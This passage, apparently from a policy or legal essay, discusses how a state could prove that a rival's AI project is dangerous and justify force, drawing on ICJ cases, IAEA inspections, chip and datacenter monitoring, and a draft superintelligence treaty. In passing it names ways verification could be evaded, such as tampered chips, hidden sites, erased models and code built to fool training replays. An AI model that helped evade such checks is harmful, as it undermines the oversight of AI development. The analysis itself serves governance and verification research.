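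That objection has less force when a state has fired missiles, because it then has to say something. It is also asking others to accept deaths and damage, not just a diplomatic rebuke. Recent practice has nevertheless been to show little evidence. The American letter of March 2026 about Iran, for example, cited no intelligence assessment. On the British view of attribution, a state could say it was satisfied about who was responsible and keep its reasons secret. But Wright was speaking about cyber operations, and the state would still carry the burden of proof if anyone took it to court.

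### Secret evidence before the Court

Article 49 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice lets the judges ask a party for documents or explanations. If the party refuses, the judges take "formal note" of the refusal. The Court can't search an office or jail an official, and the Statute does not specify what consequences the note should have.

In *Corfu Channel*, Britain became the first state to refuse the Court evidence on grounds of secrecy. Albania argued that British warships had come through the strait to intimidate it, and the Court asked for the naval orders behind the voyage. Britain withheld them, citing naval secrecy, and its witnesses would not answer questions about them. The judges held that they could not draw from this "any conclusions differing from those to which the actual events gave rise". They looked at what the ships had done, noted that the guns were in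 their normal position, and found the passage innocent.

In *Bosnian Genocide* the missing material was potentially more important. Serbia had blacked out parts of the minutes of Yugoslavia's Supreme Defence Council, the country's top military body, on grounds of national security. Bosnia asked the Court to order Serbia to produce the full minutes under Article 49, because they might show how closely Belgrade had directed the Bosnian Serb army. The Court declined, pointing out that Bosnia had plenty of other documents. In its judgment, the Court noted Bosnia's suggestion that it draw its own conclusions from the gaps, but it did not say that it had drawn any.

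Vice-President Al-Khasawneh dissented. He thought the hidden passages would probably have helped answer the central questions, and that the Court should have asked for them or at least made it easier for Bosnia to prove its case. His criticism is persuasive. A state that controls the best evidence gains a great deal if it can withhold it without penalty, and the other documents may not have answered the same questions.

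In a case about B's datacenter, both states would have secrets, but withholding them would hurt A more. If B withheld its test records, the Court might only note the refusal and let A rely on circumstantial evidence. If A withheld its intercepts, the Court couldn't consider them as evidence, and the rest of A's proof might not be enough.

The Statute allows the Court to close a hearing to the public. This would keep A's evidence from journalists and other governments, but B would still see it, because a fair trial requires that B see the case against it. B is the state from which A is trying to protect its source.

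### Disclosing evidence about an AI project

These cases concern missiles, factories and armies, so applying them to AI involves some inference. Insiders look especially exposed. A developer can record each time someone opens a test report, so B might have an exact list of, say, 40 suspects within minutes. Only a few people may understand the most alarming results. Before quoting one of these people, A might have to get them and their family out of the country, which would leave it with no one inside.

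Access to B's computer network creates a different problem, because A could use the same access for spying and for sabotage. Suppose A publishes a page of B's training code to prove what the system is for, and B then finds and closes the way A got in. A can no longer quietly degrade the training run, and a missile may be its only remaining option. B could argue that A would not have needed force if it had kept its access secret.

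Publication may also spread the danger. If B's system has written a program that shuts down power stations, publishing the program would provide excellent proof and also make it available to criminal groups. A could repair its own power stations first, but other countries with the same equipment would still be vulnerable. A full account of B's training methods could likewise help others build a similar system. Even announcing only that B was close to superintelligence might start more projects. Carnegie and Carson found that American officials had a similar fear about nuclear weapons.

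Test scores are safer to release but less convincing. If A says that B's model broke into 30 of 40 simulated power grids, others will want to know how hard the simulations were and what help the model had. The more fully A answers, the closer it comes to publishing instructions for an attack. As a compromise, A could show a single attack that relied on a flaw everyone had already fixed. That would give experts something real to examine, though B could say it proved very little about the model's present abilities.

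The Yugoslav tribunal's prosecutors had a more promising technique. They treated secret intelligence as a lead to evidence they could use openly. Suppose an intercept reveals that B's laboratory bought detailed models of A's power grid from a foreign engineering firm. A could ask the firm's government for the invoice and publish it. The invoice would be separate evidence from the intercept, and other governments could check it with the firm. B might still wonder what had led A to that firm, so the source would be safer but not completely safe.

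The technique takes time, and a lead may produce no evidence. For instance, an invoice can show that B studied the grid, but only someone who was present may know that B's leaders decided to attack it. If A has a single informant who heard that decision, it can publish his account and probably lose him, or protect him and ask the world to take its word. A might avoid that choice by showing the evidence in confidence to a few outsiders, if both A and the governments it wants to persuade trusted those outsiders.

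## Having the evidence checked by others

State A may be able to persuade other governments without exposing its informant if they trust whoever or whatever checks the evidence. The checker could be an ally's intelligence service, an international inspector, or even a sealed device attached to State B's chips. The choice depends largely on how much help A can expect from B.

| Check | Who sees what | What they can certify | Whose consent it needs | How it can fail |
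|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed briefing | A few governments see A's intelligence | The evidence exists and looks sound | A's | The audience can't question the source |
| Satellite pictures and public records | Everyone sees the same material | Where a site is and when B built it | Usually nobody's, but sellers can refuse | The pictures don't show the site's purpose |
| International inspection | Inspectors see the site, and governments see their report | Facts about the places they visited | B's | B limits their access or expels them |
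| Monitoring of chips | Inspectors or sealed devices see records of B's computing | How much computing B did and perhaps what it was for | B's | B tampers with the devices or uses a hidden site |
| Cryptographic proof | The checker sees one answer | One precise statement | B's | The statement is true but irrelevant |

### Private briefings and public records

On 2 October 2001 an American official gave NATO's governing council a secret briefing on who was behind the September 11 attacks. Lord Robertson, NATO's secretary general, then told reporters that the facts were "clear and compelling" and that the alliance's mutual-defence clause applied. The public still could not check the evidence, but nineteen governments now vouched for it instead of one.

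A would have a harder job, because NATO's members already knew that an attack had happened and only had to accept an account of who was responsible. An ally's confirmation may also not be independent, since it might rest on the same informant, as happened before the Iraq war. A would need to tell its allies enough about each source for them to rule this out. It could also brief Security Council members privately, but if B has a seat, its ambassador can attend the Council's closed meetings.

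A physical sample is easier to check than an informant's story. After a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury in March 2018, Britain invited the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to take its own samples. The organisation confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical but did not say who had made it. It published a summary and gave the chemical's name only to member governments. If A had stolen a copy of B's model, it could similarly let a neutral laboratory test the copy. The laboratory could certify what the model could do, but A would still have to prove that the copy came from B.

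Public material can confirm part of a secret without exposing it. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. That December an American research institute published commercial satellite pictures of the site, and in February 2003 IAEA inspectors saw centrifuges there. The pictures showed where to look, but the inspectors had to go inside to find out what the buildings were for.

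A could use building permits, electricity contracts and satellite pictures in the same way, though remote detection would have the same limits as for any datacenter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats such material only as a supplement to stronger checks. Commercial pictures also aren't always available. In October 2001, the Pentagon bought exclusive rights to a leading commercial satellite's images of Afghanistan.

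### Inspectors on the site

The IAEA can inspect a country's nuclear material because the country has agreed to it. The country declares what it has, and inspectors count, seal and film it and take samples. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the IAEA's samples suggested that it had done so several times.

In a closed session in February 1993, the agency showed its board American satellite photographs of two sites where North Korea seemed to be hiding nuclear waste. The board supported a special inspection. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which called on the country to comply but imposed no penalty.

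This is close to the best A could hope for. The inspectors' samples raised doubts that did not depend on American intelligence, and the photographs then suggested where to look. But the inspectors could show only that the declaration was unreliable. They could not say how much plutonium North Korea had hidden, let alone whether it meant to attack anyone.

No treaty gives an international agency similar rights over AI datacenters, and nuclear inspection methods suit them imperfectly. Uranium can leave particles that inspectors find years later, but B could copy an AI model elsewhere and erase the original before inspectors arrived. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a country protect its secrets during a challenge inspection by covering equipment and logging off computers. That is sensible in a chemical factory, but inspectors at a datacenter would need to examine the computers.

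### Checking the computing itself

Baker and colleagues divide the technical problem into two parts. Inspectors must first check the computing that B declares, including whether its models came from the training it describes and whether they pass agreed tests. They must then look for undeclared computing at known and hidden datacenters. The proposals cover projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, so they would miss smaller experiments.

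Chips could keep some of the records themselves. A chip can check that it is running approved software, log its work and sign the log with a secret key. Companies already use some of these features for cybersecurity, but rival states would need much stronger versions. A would worry that B had altered the chips, and B would worry that a foreign manufacturer had built in a back door. B might have to replace its older chips.

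Monitored datacenters would rely on separate devices that both sides had examined. Network taps could copy the data that chips send one another, and power meters and other sensors could help estimate how hard the chips were working. A site with 10,000 chips has 300,000 chip-days available in a 30-day month. If B declares 210,000 chip-days of work and the sensors indicate 290,000, B would have to explain the difference of 80,000.

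Inspectors could also test whether B's account of a training run is true. B would save the state of the model at regular intervals, and the inspectors would repeat randomly chosen intervals on a small cluster of computers that both sides guarded. If 5 percent of the intervals were false, 60 random checks would have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95^60) of catching at least one. This assumes that repeating a false interval always exposes it. But the same computation can give slightly different results each time, and B might design code and data to fool the test.

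Cryptography could keep B's secrets from the inspectors. B would first give them a hash of its model, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. The inspectors could not reconstruct the model from the hash, but B could not later swap in another model without changing the hash. B could then use a zero-knowledge proof to convince them that a statement about the hidden files was true, such as "this model took fewer than 10^24 operations to train", without revealing anything else.

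Hashes are used every day, and some cryptocurrencies rely on zero-knowledge proofs. Researchers have also produced such proofs for fairly small AI models, but proving an entire frontier training run this way would take far more computing than the run itself. A more practical proposal is to put the secret files on a sealed computer that reports only the agreed answer, though the two sides would first have to build one they both trusted.

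Whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and ordinary spying need little new technology, and Baker and colleagues think these methods could provide some assurance fairly soon. Baker and colleagues also outline plausible solutions to the problems with chips and monitoring devices, but they expect that states could probably get around checks that rely on this hardware until researchers make substantial progress.

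### Computing is not danger

Suppose the inspectors prove beyond doubt that B used 4 × 10^24 operations to train a model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025) estimate roughly the same figure for DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download. B might have used that computing to build another chatbot or a system for attacking power grids.

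A low total would not prove that the model was safe either, because better algorithms let developers build more capable models with less computing. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfectly verified limit on computing or test scores needs a separate argument that it addresses the danger. Verified test results would bring A closer to proving what B's model could do, but not what B intended to do with it.

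These tools also need B's cooperation, which B would have good reason to withhold if it were planning an attack. They would therefore do more to help an innocent B clear itself than to help A prove B's guilt.

### Review before and after a strike

In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a way to make governments answer for claims about future threats. A state seeking to use preventive force would sign a contract with a diverse group of other states. It would present its evidence to the Security Council beforehand, as the UN's High-level Panel also recommended that year, and agree to let an impartial body investigate afterwards.

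The investigators would check whether the state's claims were accurate and its use of force was proportionate. If the state was wrong, it would face penalties, and it could put money in escrow in advance so that it could not refuse to pay. The 1981 agreements that ended the American hostage crisis in Iran used escrow. States that opposed a justified action could also face penalties, such as having to help pay for reconstruction, according to *Grasping neither war nor peace* (Banta, 2018).

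Penalties could make A's claim more believable before anyone saw its sources. Suppose A deposits $100 billion and will lose it if investigators find that B's project was harmless. If A privately thinks the project is 90 percent likely to be dangerous, and the investigators are always right, A expects to lose $10 billion. If A thinks the likelihood is only 30 percent, it expects to lose $70 billion. A government that was bluffing would be less willing to accept those terms.

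The scheme works only if investigators can find the truth. If they were right 90 percent of the time, the expected losses would be $18 billion and $66 billion. If they could only guess, both would be $50 billion, and nobody could judge from the deposit how confident A was. A missile strike might destroy the model and its records. A government that sincerely feared extinction might also pay any sum on very weak evidence.

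A veto could block the scheme before or after a strike. If a permanent member vetoed the use of force, Buchanan and Keohane would let the state take its case to a coalition of democracies. Critics objected that this gave some countries special rights over others. In later work on humanitarian intervention, Buchanan and Keohane came to doubt such a coalition, partly because China and Russia would see it as hostile. To keep an attacker from vetoing the investigators' findings, they suggested that the Council agree in advance to treat decisions on the report and penalties as procedural, so that they would need nine votes and couldn't be vetoed, though a permanent member could refuse to agree to this.

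Delay is a harder problem because, as Buchanan and Keohane accept, a state usually learns more by waiting but may lose its ability to act. Britain and France had better evidence against Germany in 1939 than in 1936, but stopping Germany had become more difficult. If A presented its case to the Council, B could copy its model to another site while the members were still reviewing the evidence.

Banta reports the philosopher David Luban's practical objection that the necessary institutions do not exist and may not for the foreseeable future. Other critics doubt that any institution short of a world sovereign could bind the states that took part. Buchanan replies that powerful states have a reason to submit because they need credibility and allies. That may persuade a government that needs other countries' bases or troops, but it is less likely to persuade one that can sabotage a datacenter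 alone.

Better procedures might also leave a moral objection unanswered. *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal*, part of a 2005 debate titled *Governing the Preventive Use of Force*, argues that Buchanan and Keohane never show how a state becomes liable to attack for aggression that others only expect. Even if A convinced every reviewer that B would probably attack, critics could still argue that B had not yet done anything to forfeit its protection.

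### Suspected violations under a draft treaty

A treaty could simplify A's case by changing what A has to prove. The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. It would also ban groups of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored sites. If A found 500 H100s in an undeclared warehouse, it would have proved a violation without knowing what B was using them for.

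The limit on chips makes it hard to secretly break the limit on training. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. At half that speed, 16 H100s would need about four years to reach 10^24 operations, while 5,000 would need less than five days.

Investigators could gather evidence from supply records, mandatory reports, power use, intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. They would also interview researchers and check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. An unfamiliar algorithm would count as evidence of banned research.

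The United States and China would each keep their own means of verifying compliance, because neither would trust the other. A technical body would coordinate the checks, but the agreement's Executive Council would initially have only those two members. If one accused the other, the council would have no neutral member to weigh the evidence.

If members confirmed that someone was working towards superintelligence, they would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions. They could then escalate to other ways to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. Proof of a violation would justify the first steps much more easily than a missile strike. Breaking a limit on computing is not an armed attack, and the UN Charter prevails over conflicting treaties, so A would still need the Security Council's authorisation or a valid claim of self-defence. (Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet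 have the political will for such an agreement.)

### The US–China incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to the official statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described the channel as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

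A week later, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more communication about AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent emphasised an agreement to keep humans involved in major military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither Global Times nor AsiaOne reported that the channel had opened.

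The channel seems better suited to reporting a country's own incidents than to accusing the other side. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. He says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify the other side. If A used the channel to accuse B of running a secret project, B would learn what A knew, and no third party would judge whether A was right.

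A state could use a private channel to ask whether an intrusion was an accident before treating it as an attack, and a record of ignored warnings might later support its claim that it had tried peaceful measures. The United States and the Soviet Union had a confidential commission where each could question the other's compliance with their arms control agreements. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that appeared to break the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Soviet officials said it was for tracking spacecraft and did not admit the violation until 1989. The two governments could argue about the radar in private, but the commission could not settle the question quickly.

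Distrust may limit the new channel too. When American officials raised runaway AI in talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed the danger as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that China naturally saw American proposals for limits as "a trap". On 20 November, without waiting for a private channel, Bessent said on television that "dangerous" Chinese AI was being used in cyberattacks.

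### What a refusal proves

If B refuses every inspection, A will say that B has something to hide. This argument is strongest when B has already accepted a duty to cooperate. Baker and colleagues note that a refusal could create a presumption of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and that a treaty could make refusal itself a violation. Without such a rule, any state could avoid being found in violation by refusing inspection.

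Past refusals to allow inspections have had different explanations. North Korea kept inspectors away from two suspected nuclear waste sites and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Iraq obstructed UN inspectors for years, but by 2003 it no longer had the weapons they were looking for.

B might have a good reason to refuse inspections even if its project was harmless. A visitor could copy a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and would then have most of what B had paid for. Inspections might also reveal targets for an attack. Iran let the IAEA inspect Natanz and Fordow, and the United States bombed both in June 2025. B also can't be sure that inspectors work only for their agency, since American intelligence used UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government.

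Suppose, with invented numbers, that B's project has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. Suppose also that governments with dangerous projects refuse inspection 95 percent of the time, and that those with harmless projects refuse 70 percent of the time because they fear theft or attack. B's refusal then multiplies the odds of danger by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4, which raises the probability only to about 13 percent.

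Suppose A offers better terms. Inspectors from neutral countries would use sealed computers that report only agreed answers, and A would promise not to attack while they worked. If only 20 percent of governments with harmless projects would refuse those terms, a refusal raises the probability to about 35 percent. That is a good reason to investigate further, but it is still well short of the balance of probabilities.

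A can therefore make B's refusal more informative by removing B's innocent reasons to refuse. A could also open its own datacenters to the same inspectors. If A's companies would reject the terms A is offering B, other governments should not treat B's refusal as strong evidence.
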